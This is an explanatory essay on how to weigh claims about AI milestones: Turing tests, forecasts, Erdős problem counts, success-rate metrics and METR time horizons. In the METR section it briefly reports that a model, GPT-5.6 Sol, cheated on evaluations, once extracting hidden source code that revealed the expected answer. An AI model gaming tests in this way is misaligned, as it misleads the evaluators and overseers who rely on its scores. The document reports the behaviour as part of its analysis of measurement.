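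Readers of such headlines mostly want to know whether AI can do research, and peer review is only a proxy for that. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this without relying on peer review. They gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the output. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

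### "AI passes the Turing test"

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. He left the details open, so organisers have had to decide who judges, for how long, what the machine may pretend to be, and how many judges it has to fool.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who spoke English as a second language. In five-minute conversations, it convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%, based on Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Turing never offered that figure as a pass mark. If the program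 had convinced one judge fewer, it would have scored exactly 30%. It had scored 29% at a similar event two years earlier.

The persona helped Goostman a lot, because judges could blame a clumsy sentence, or a failure to answer a simple factual question, on the boy's age and his English. So the entry on the list that Goostman satisfied is something like "fools a third of judges for five minutes while posing as someone they expect little from".

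Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter trial for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge talked to a person and a program side by side for five minutes and had to pick the human, so a program that nobody could tell from a person would be picked half the time. Some programs got a persona prompt, an instruction to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others got only an instruction to convince the judge that they were human.

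| Model | Judges picked it as the human, with persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed comfortably: judges picked it more often than they picked the actual person. Without it, the same model failed. Yet its 36% would have cleared the bar of 2014. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, got 23% in the same trial, which suggests that a bar of 30% is not far above what confusion and guesswork will produce. (The two events differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.)

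Goostman and GPT-4.5 both succeeded by using a persona, but Goostman's persona excused bad answers. GPT-4.5's persona gave it a manner of speaking, and the model still had to keep up a conversation with native speakers. GPT-4.5's result also held in two separate groups of participants, students and paid online workers, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

In order of difficulty, the list might run from fooling a third of judges, to fooling half of them when each talks to only one partner, to matching a person when each judge talks to both. In an earlier trial by Jones and Bergen, in which each judge talked to only one partner, GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time and people did 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed if the bar is one half, but not if the bar is human performance. Long conversations with expert judges are harder still. When Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet in 2002 on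 whether a machine would pass by 2029, they settled on two-hour interviews. GPT-4.5's result is well above Goostman's on this list but well below the top.

### Forecasts leave the same freedom to the judge

Naming a milestone in advance keeps a forecaster from picking the task after the fact, but if the wording is loose, whoever scores the forecast can still pick it.

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the wording of 32 narrow tasks from a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do them. One task was to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and another was to write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. It is unclear whether the song must actually chart. If it must, a famous performer could get a mediocre song into the Top 40. If not, somebody has to judge the quality of a song that never charted.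 The New York Times also publishes several best-seller lists, and some are much easier to get onto than others.

The wording requires the system to deliver the complete song as an audio file, so AI-written lyrics with a human singer would not count. The median respondent gave the song an even chance within ten years, by 2026. Anyone who scores that forecast now has to decide whether "Rubberz" counts, starting with how much of it the AI made and whether it rose high enough, since a song can make the Hot 100 without reaching the top forty.

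In February 2023 a researcher carefully went through all 32 tasks and judged that AI had achieved ten of them, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The interval reflects the researcher's uncertainty about how many tasks AI had already achieved.

Some of the judgments were close. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players at the video game StarCraft II, but the task was to beat the best players. The researcher first counted this as achieved, then changed it to not achieved after readers objected. The task "Explain its game play" was changed from not achieved to achieved. The researcher counted beating people at Angry Birds as not achieved, probably because no leading laboratory had seriously tried, although the survey question was only about what a laboratory could do within a year if it chose to.

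Reversing two such debatable calls would have removed most of the experts' advantage over someone who answers 50% every time. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance, its squared gap is 0.01 if the task counts as not achieved and 0.81 if it counts as achieved. Changing that call from not achieved to achieved therefore adds 0.8/32, or 0.025, to the average. Reversing the call on game explanations moved the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. (The StarCraft call made no difference, because the forecast there was 50%.) Also reversing the call on whether AI could write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade would have made it 0.24. The researcher thought this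 second reversal would be reasonable too, since Microsoft released its Bing chatbot at about that time.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, tried to be more precise in its question about when the first "weakly general AI" would arrive. A single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, answer at least 90% of a set of questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Requiring all four is much stricter than requiring any one, because a system with an independent 50% chance at each would do at least one of them 94% of the time but all four only 6% of the time.

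The judge still has some discretion. The Turing test has to be of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chat programs that ended without ever awarding that medal, and it is unclear whether five-minute chats with students would count. The system must also have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which is almost impossible to check for a model trained on much of the web. The precise wording also narrows the question to the date of four specific feats, so quoting the answer as a date for general AI brings back the vagueness that the wording removed.

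Newman objects to milestones of the form "an AI does [X] for the first time" where X is broad. For example, a simple program called Racter achieved "first published book by an AI" in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations. In one passage, a jackal skips "happily and sloppily" while it watches a crow. Newman doubts that anyone would have published the book if a person had written it.

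Racter's book fits this procedure. If a headline's claim is broad, many results could have earned it, and the first success will usually be one of the easier ones. This selection effect occurs even if nobody deliberately picks an easy task. Newman would therefore exclude any result that is publishable only because an AI produced it, and would wait for several results across different fields before concluding that AI had crossed an important threshold. He also admits that only two of the milestones he proposes seem free of flaws: excelling at the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

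### When two judges' lists differ

The list is also a judgement, as a defender of a milestone claim can point out. There is no correct list, and a sceptic can make almost any success look small by adding entries. But two judges can each write a list independently and then see whether the differences matter.

Suppose one judge of "AI writes a peer-reviewed paper" counts only papers that a machine wrote entirely and people reviewed, while another judge also counts papers with some human editing and venues with AI reviewers. The second judge's list is much longer, but The AI Scientist's workshop paper is near the easy end of both lists, so the judges can agree about it without settling their other differences. They disagree about Zochi's paper. The strict judge excludes it because people made the figures and answered the reviewers, while the lenient judge counts it as one of the hardest successes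 so far. They can then argue about whether that help could have made the difference between acceptance and rejection.

The two judges can also compare how surprising the headline would be under each list. If one judge lists 5 routes and the other 15, and each route has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 41% on the short list and 79% on the long one, so the headline shouldn't be very surprising on either. If each route has a 1% chance, the figures are 5% and 14%, and the success is fairly surprising on both lists.

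Adding hard entries to the list hardly changes these figures, because a result that is almost never achieved adds almost nothing to the chance of a headline. Easy entries do change them, so a judge who adds one should have evidence that it would have made news. The best place to look is the claimant's own record. For example, Intology mentioned in its Zochi announcement that it had already demonstrated AI-generated work at workshops, so workshops clearly belong on its list. If nobody has ever announced anything like the proposed entry, the judge should probably leave it out.

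## Counting the tasks that were attempted

An outsider can list the tasks that could have led to a milestone claim, but only the people who ran the system know how many they tried. Mathematics has better records of this than most fields, because researchers often take open problems from a public list and some publish how many they attempted.

### The Erdős problems

AI announcements often feature problems from Thomas Bloom's online index of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who published more than 1,500 papers and left hundreds of unsolved problems in them and elsewhere. Each problem in the index has its own page, a discussion thread and a status of, roughly, "open" or "solved". On 31 October 2025 the index held 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to the chapter by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

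Sawhney and Sellke explain that, in practice, a problem is called "open" when at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and not found one. A problem can therefore be open because generations of experts failed to solve it, or because nobody cared enough to try.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, says that their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", as reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Some are among the hardest questions in mathematics, while many of the easier ones have had no serious study. So when an AI system solves a 50-year-old problem, it may be one that nobody had seriously tried to solve.

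Problem 397 was one of several that AI systems solved in January 2026. It turned out to be from a 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that mathematicians generally regard that month's solutions as low-hanging fruit.

Problem 728 has a better claim to be a milestone. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no known earlier solution in the literature. But the problem statement on the website was vague. The first AI proof settled one reading of it, and it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that reading. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro then produced an argument for a stricter version. Harmonic's system Aristotle corrected small errors in the argument and translated it into Lean,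 a language in which a computer can check proofs. A tally would show one problem and one success, although the systems had worked on at least two versions of the problem.

### Failures stay private

Tao also warned that people seldom report their failures. Someone who pastes an Erdős problem into a chatbot and gets a proof will post it, and the post may go viral, but someone who gets nonsense closes the window without reporting it. Anyone who judges by the posts will conclude that the chatbot nearly always succeeds.

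(Failures do come out when they belong to a competitor. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating published proofs into Lean, mentions that Aristotle failed on both of its test papers after tens of hours.)

Readers can easily mistake a count of successes for a success rate. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, a repost of a TechCrunch article from January 2026, reported that 15 Erdős problems had moved from open to solved since Christmas and that 11 of the solutions credited AI. AI therefore played a part in 73% of the newly solved problems. That percentage would be the same whether people had made a hundred attempts with AI or a hundred thousand, so it isn't a success rate.

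Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that includes the failures. Only 1 to 2% of attempts succeeded, with the successes clustered among the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The same article reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had just solved problem 281, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. That success is compatible with a low success rate because a single solution doesn't show how often AI succeeds. If the database depends on people logging their own failures, the true rate is probably even lower.

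Tao also estimated that 1 to 2% of open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of early 2026 to solve with minimal human help. On the October 2025 count, that would be 7 to 14 problems. This share would have to match the success rate per attempt only if people chose problems at random and the tools solved every easy one they tried. In practice, people look for easy problems, which raises the success rate, and the tools sometimes fail on problems within their reach, which lowers it.

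Tao also noticed that the more of the work the AI did, the simpler the solution tended to be. This is partly because an autonomous system can easily be run on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. A person who works closely with the AI can only take on a few problems and will probably choose ones that matter. So when an AI is reported to have solved a problem alone, the problem tends to be easy, and there tend to be many attempts that readers don't see.

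### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

A team at Google DeepMind avoided the reporting problem by working through the list systematically. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that AI screened 700 conjectures labelled open in Bloom's index, and human experts then evaluated the output. The team classified 13 of the 700 as addressed. The system had found seemingly new solutions to five of these, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

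*From Solvers to Research* cautions that 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, isn't a rate of successful proofs, although it appears to confirm the database. The 13 include old solutions that somebody located as well as new ones, and the 700 are problems labeled open, which nobody had independently confirmed to be open.

The first reason matters more here. Counting only the five new solutions cuts the figure to 0.7%. Also removing the eight problems that turned out to have solutions already leaves 692, and the rate is still 0.7%. Even if another 100 problems had forgotten solutions, it would rise only to 0.8%. Chance is a bigger source of uncertainty than the labels, since five successes out of 700 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.7%.

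Whether the eight should count depends on the claim. Finding an old solution is useful to whoever maintains the list, so a claim that AI helps clear up the Erdős problems can fairly include all 13. But a claim that AI solves open problems can't fairly include the eight, because they had already been solved.

*LeanMarathon* cites a third percentage from the same study. It notes that the DeepMind team marked 200 candidate solutions as correct or incorrect, and that only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". That is 13 solutions, the same as the number of problems addressed.

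| Fraction | Percentage | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 200 | 6.5% | How often a graded candidate solution was worth having |
| 13 of 700 | 1.9% | How many listed problems the team could cross off |
| 5 of 700 | 0.7% | How many problems the system solved in an apparently new way |

A press office could quote any of the three figures as "the success rate", although the highest is nine times the lowest. The top row also indicates how much work was involved, because experts had to reject 187 candidates to find the 13.

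Formal proofs remove most of that work, because a computer can check whether each one is correct. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) reports running a system on 353 statements written in Lean, of which it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Comparing this with 0.7% doesn't show that the formal method is more than three times as good, because the two teams started from different sets of problems. A problem gets into the formal set only if somebody has written it in Lean, which is easier for some branches of mathematics than for others.

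### OpenAI's ten results and its 372

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" found by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, there had been no progress on the central question of any of these problems for at least ten years, and most had been stuck for far longer. The problems ranged from packing spheres in high dimensions to the security of lattice cryptography, and three were on the Erdős list. Each result came with a Lean certificate. Tao's caveat about neglected problems applies less here, because OpenAI could point to substantial interest from specialists in every one.

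The announcement left out how many problems the model had tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote the same day that OpenAI had said what the solutions cost, but not how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.

A month later, a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted "inside sources" as saying that the team had tried something like 500 problems, and calculated a success rate of about 2%. OpenAI has not confirmed the 500. The number solved is also uncertain, because "a selection" may mean that the model solved more than ten problems and OpenAI picked the most interesting. If it solved 25 out of 500, the rate was 5%. The August announcement did not say how many problems the model attempted or how many it solved in total.

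OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger and included the number of problems attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the 722 papers fall into 372 groups, and OpenAI put the number of problems its model had tried at roughly 4,000. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gives the same total, also from OpenAI, so the two reports amount to one source. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish, and lists statistics on attempted problems among the details it released for transparency.

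Several different rates can be calculated from these numbers. Gavin Leech, Lucca Fraser and Peli Grietzer analysed the release within days. They report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the 372 groups, or families, contain a full solution, another 27% solve special cases, and 42% have a complete Lean certificate.

| What gets counted | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
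| Papers | 722 | 18% |
| Families, with full or partial results | 372 | 9.3% |
| Families with a full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Families with a complete Lean certificate, as of 10 October | About 156 | 3.9% |

The top row divides papers by problems, a mistake that a hurried reader might make. There are nearly two papers per family, so this counts many successes twice.

The choice between the second and third rows depends on what "success" means. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes the 372 as results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Saying that the model "solved 372 out of 4,000" therefore counts about 138 partial results as solutions. Partial progress can be worth more than a full solution to a smaller problem. One of the most admired papers in the release proved that the Riemann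 zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which astonished number theorists even though it fell well short of the Riemann hypothesis. But a headline that includes partial results in its total should call them advances rather than solutions.

The bottom row is a minimum, because OpenAI said it would add certificates as it obtained them, and lacking one doesn't make a result wrong. The row can also include partial results, since a certificate may cover only a special case. Because 63% and 42% add up to 105%, at least 5% of the families have both a full solution and a certificate, and at most 42% do. If certificates were equally common among full and partial results, about 26% of the families would have both, or 2.5% of the 4,000 problems.

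By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Four days is a short time to look for mistakes in 722 papers. But even if a fifth of the 216 or so families without certificates eventually proved wrong, a far larger share than was withdrawn in the first few days, the total would drop from 372 to about 329, and the rate from 9.3% to 8.2%. Choosing whether to count partial results makes three times as much difference.

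Overlap between problems is harder to assess. If the list of 4,000 includes several versions of the same question, there are fewer distinct problems and the rate is higher. With 3,000 distinct problems, 372 families would be 12.4%. One family might also settle several entries, which would raise the share of entries settled. Readers can't detect either kind of overlap from the total. They would need the full list, including the 3,600 or so problems on which the model made no progress.

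The successes depend on one another. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof uses two other new results from the same release, and that four other papers cite the result on the zeta function. The release therefore contains clusters of results whose correctness is linked, so a margin of error that treats the 372 as independent trials will be too narrow.

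The number of runs per problem also complicates the count. According to Slashdot, OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. This describes how the successful runs worked, but not how many runs each problem got. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs, so a success rate of 9.3% per problem could mean a rate of only about 1% per run if each problem got ten runs. Most mathematicians wouldn't mind as long as the proof is right, but the difference matters a great deal to somebody who plans to give the model one problem and wait for an answer.

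The procedure also varied, since the zeta function result did not come from OpenAI's standard one. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing than the average of about three hours on ChatGPT Pro. One exception hardly affects a total of 372, but readers who apply that average to the zeta function result, the most famous in the collection, would probably underestimate the computing it needed.

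After these adjustments, the October figures support the claim that, of about 4,000 problems OpenAI chose, its model made notable progress on roughly one in 11 and fully solved roughly one in 17. That is extraordinary for one model's work over a single summer. But these rates are not the model's chance of solving an open problem drawn from mathematics at large, because OpenAI did not choose the 4,000 at random. It may have left out problems that seemed hopeless or hard to state, or easy ones because they weren't worth a paper.

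An outside list avoids part of this difficulty. Leech and colleagues report that the release has proofs for 90 (18%) of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI can't have inflated that percentage by hiding failures, because all 500 are in the denominator whether the model tried them or not. The figure is only as good as the ranking, and it is valid only if the ranking was fixed before the release. The 18% is also twice the rate for the whole list of 4,000, so either the ranking favours problems that suit AI or more important problems aren't necessarily harder.

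The August and October releases can't be used to compute a growth rate, even though the reported results rose from ten to 372 in just over two months. The ten August results were a selection. OpenAI required in August that a problem had seen no progress for a decade, but in October it counted partial progress. The figure of 500 attempts in August is also only a rumour. If it is right, attempts rose eightfold and successes 37-fold, so more attempts alone would not account for the increase. OpenAI's model may well have improved a great deal.

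### When nobody gives a count

The first step is to ask the developer for a count. "How many did you try?" is too vague, since an honest developer could answer with the number of problems, runs or weeks. Better questions are how many distinct problems the model worked on, how many runs each one got, who chose the problems and when, what counted as a success, and whether the announcement includes every success or only the best. OpenAI has shown that a company can answer the first of these questions. The opening sentence of its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that the company ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians.

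If the model is public, a sceptic can also estimate the rate without the developer's help by running the model on a random sample of problems. This was impossible with the October release because OpenAI had not made the model available.

The next place to look is a public tracker, though most trackers record successes better than failures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers in which AI helped with open problems, lists what the papers claim but does not treat its list as a definitive count of problems solved. One entry, the disproof of a conjecture from 1979, credits five models from three companies. To calculate a success rate for one of those models, a reader would need to know what each of the five contributed and how many other conjectures the same team had given them.

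Trackers also lag behind new results. *From Solvers to Research* took its counts from the Erdős wiki on 4 September 2026, but the latest data there were from 30 June, so the counts missed the three Erdős problems in OpenAI's August release. *About FrontierMath* describes a different kind of tracker. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, chose a set of open problems and graded them by importance, so that successes can be counted out of a known total. Its newer FrontierMath Erdős does the same with 68 Erdős problems and a default budget of $300 for each. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI built it because the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments that produced them.

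When there is no count or tracker, a reader can use the developer's budget to estimate the lowest possible success rate. Dividing the most the developer could have spent by the cost of one attempt gives the largest possible number of attempts. Dividing the number of successes by that figure gives the lowest possible success rate.

For the August release, OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies charge for their models.) That total leaves out failed attempts, and OpenAI could have afforded a great many of them. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, trying the rumoured 500 problems would have cost $100,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A budget of $1 million would have paid for 5,000 attempts, in which case ten successes would be a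 success rate of 0.2%.

A small misreading can change the result substantially. Willison took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem. If so, $1 million would pay for only 500 attempts, and the lowest possible rate would be 2%, ten times as high. The assumption about failures can also be wrong in either direction. Failures cost less than successes if the system gives up early, and more if it keeps going until it reaches a time limit.

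Budgets are much more informative about the number of attempts when each attempt is expensive. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a swarm of 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. A hundred secret failures on that scale would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so there were probably few. By contrast, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average October result cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, comparable to the bill for Navier–Stokes alone. As attempts get cheaper, labs can afford more unreported failures, so an announcement without a count of attempts becomes weaker evidence of a high success rate.

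If none of these methods gives a useful number, the result still supports an existence claim. Epoch AI treats AI's early successes on research problems, such as the one on unit distances, as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The August release established that an internal version of Astra could produce ten specific proofs. To decide whether an eleventh problem was worth giving to the model, a mathematician had to wait for a count of the problems attempted, or try it.

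## Checking the metric, the threshold and the test conditions

Even when a developer publishes every attempt, somebody has to decide what counts as a success, and the same runs can support several headlines. Four ways of scoring are common:

- Single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, is the share of all attempts that are correct.
- Success in any of k attempts, or pass@k, credits the model with a question if at least one of its k answers is right.
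- A majority vote takes k answers to the same question and submits the most common one. A stricter version also requires more than half of the answers to agree.
- Success in all k attempts credits the model only if it never gets the question wrong.

Suppose two models, Steady and Erratic, each answer ten questions five times, first without tools and then with a calculator and a search engine. Steady gets each question right either every time or never. Erratic gets most questions right some of the time, and its wrong answers to any one question are all different. Tied votes count as failures.

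| Model and condition | Correct answers out of five, for each question | One attempt | Any of five | Most common answer | More than half | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, no tools | 5 5 5 5 5 0 0 0 0 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic, no tools | 5 4 3 2 2 2 1 1 1 0 | 42% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Steady, with tools | 5 5 5 5 5 5 0 0 0 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
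| Erratic, with tools | 5 5 5 4 4 3 2 1 0 0 | 58% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 30% |

Erratic's 50 attempts without tools can give a score anywhere from 10% to 90%. Steady scores higher with one attempt per question, but Erratic scores higher with two. If Erratic got a question right in two of five attempts, both attempts are wrong in three of the ten possible pairs, so at least one of two attempts would be right 70% of the time. The same calculation for all ten questions gives Erratic 62% with two attempts, against 50% for Steady.

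Any-of-five is a sensible metric when something can check the answers easily, as Lean does for proofs. Without a checker, a user with five different answers doesn't know which to believe. A majority vote works without a checker if the answers are easy to compare, so it suits a numerical problem better than an essay. All-of-five may be the most relevant metric for a system that works unattended.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k also helps show whether a model fails by chance or keeps failing the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%, so most of its failures were on tasks that it kept failing. The metric also changes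 how large Astra's advantage looks, because Sol failed about 3.7 times as often as Astra when both had one attempt but about 39 times as often when both had four.

One document can mix these metrics. In its evaluation methods for an earlier Muse Spark model, Meta counted a ZeroBench task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, following that benchmark's leaderboard, but averaged single attempts for the programming test SWE-bench. Each choice has a good reason, but the percentages measure different things.

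Tools can change a ranking too, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. In Anthropic's June 2026 figures, reproduced by CodingFleet, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 without tools, 44.4% to 41.4%, but lost to it with tools, 51.4% to 52.2%. A bigger computing budget can matter even more. According to *Life After Llama*, an outside test put Meta's first Muse Spark model at 39.9% on the same exam in its ordinary thinking mode, while Meta reported 58% in a mode that runs several agents in parallel.

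### Partial credit and sudden jumps

Many tasks have several parts, so the scorer must also decide whether to give partial credit. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports scores with and without it on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5 beat Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3% to 66.9%. When only finished tasks counted, Muse Spark 1.3 won by 32.0% to 31.4%. Both leads are small, but each company could have announced the one in its favor.

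All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden, because it hides improvement on individual steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish the task only 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it will finish 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time.

The choice of metric was at the core of a dispute about "emergent abilities", which researchers had described as absent in small language models and appearing abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the metric. When they scored arithmetic by whether the whole answer was correct, models in the GPT-3 family seemed to improve suddenly with size. When they scored the same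 outputs by how many symbols had to be changed to correct them, the models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

Later work indicates that the metric explains some sudden jumps but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against how well each model predicted text rather than against its size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then they improved. This pattern held under graded metrics too. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific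 wrong answers offered.

A graded metric, with its smoother curve, is better for anticipating an ability, but an all-or-nothing metric may be better for deciding when to rely on it. If a model calculates a payment and gets one digit wrong, the customer can't use the result, even though a graded metric would give it partial credit.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports ability as a length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

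1. People with the relevant skills do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records its successes and failures.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, so that each doubling of the length counts as an equal step.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For an 80% horizon, it reads the same curve at 80%.

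The curve is a logistic one, which has a simple form in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The odds are 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 at the 80% horizon.

METR's time horizons for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of about 5.5 implies that b is about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of roughly half a minute, so the same data could support a headline about two-hour tasks or thirty-second ones. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and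 that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The two levels can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was under three hours. But METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes.

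The shape of the curve may explain part of this. METR (2026) cautions that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model starts succeeding on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

These figures are from 2025, and newer models are harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. The model once extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A tester can count a cheated task as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and METR found that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,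 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities METR tracks are also "getting harder to measure".

The mix of tasks matters as much as the reliability level. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of debugging tasks and 20% of data analysis tasks that take a person an hour. If a test has equal numbers of each, the system succeeds on half of them and its horizon is one hour. If three quarters are debugging tasks, the success rate at one hour rises to 65%. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the horizon is then about two hours. If three quarters are data analysis tasks instead, the horizon is about 28 minutes.

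Horizons on real tasks differ by more than this. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites an analysis that applied the method to chess and estimated that computers of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days. On an earlier version of OSWorld, people needed a median of about 112 seconds per task, and the best systems of May 2025 succeeded on little more than 40% of the tasks. That suggests a horizon of under two minutes, while the best horizon on METR's software tasks at the time was about an hour.

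A long horizon may also rest on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for models at the time, and noted that one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon. Most of those tasks were in cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies train for anyway. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less, which left little to test stronger models on. It had just released a new version of the test with longer tasks and without some flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, the estimated pace of progress was then much faster than before. Comparing the old and new estimates mixes the effect of better models with the effect of different tasks.

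Success rates also depend on how the work is graded. METR mostly uses automatic checks in its tests, and it found that success drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. A claim that a model "can do five-hour tasks" should therefore state the reliability level, the kind of task and the grading method.

### The coding scores of September 2026

At the start of September 2026, four companies released AI models within about a week. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collected the models' scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. From these scores alone, Meta appears to have the best programming model.

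Marie objects that the four scores don't come from one controlled experiment. On a test like this, a score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop. Marie cites researchers who raised the score of the same GPT-4 Turbo model by 10.7 percentage points with a better harness, more than the gap between the highest and lowest September scores.

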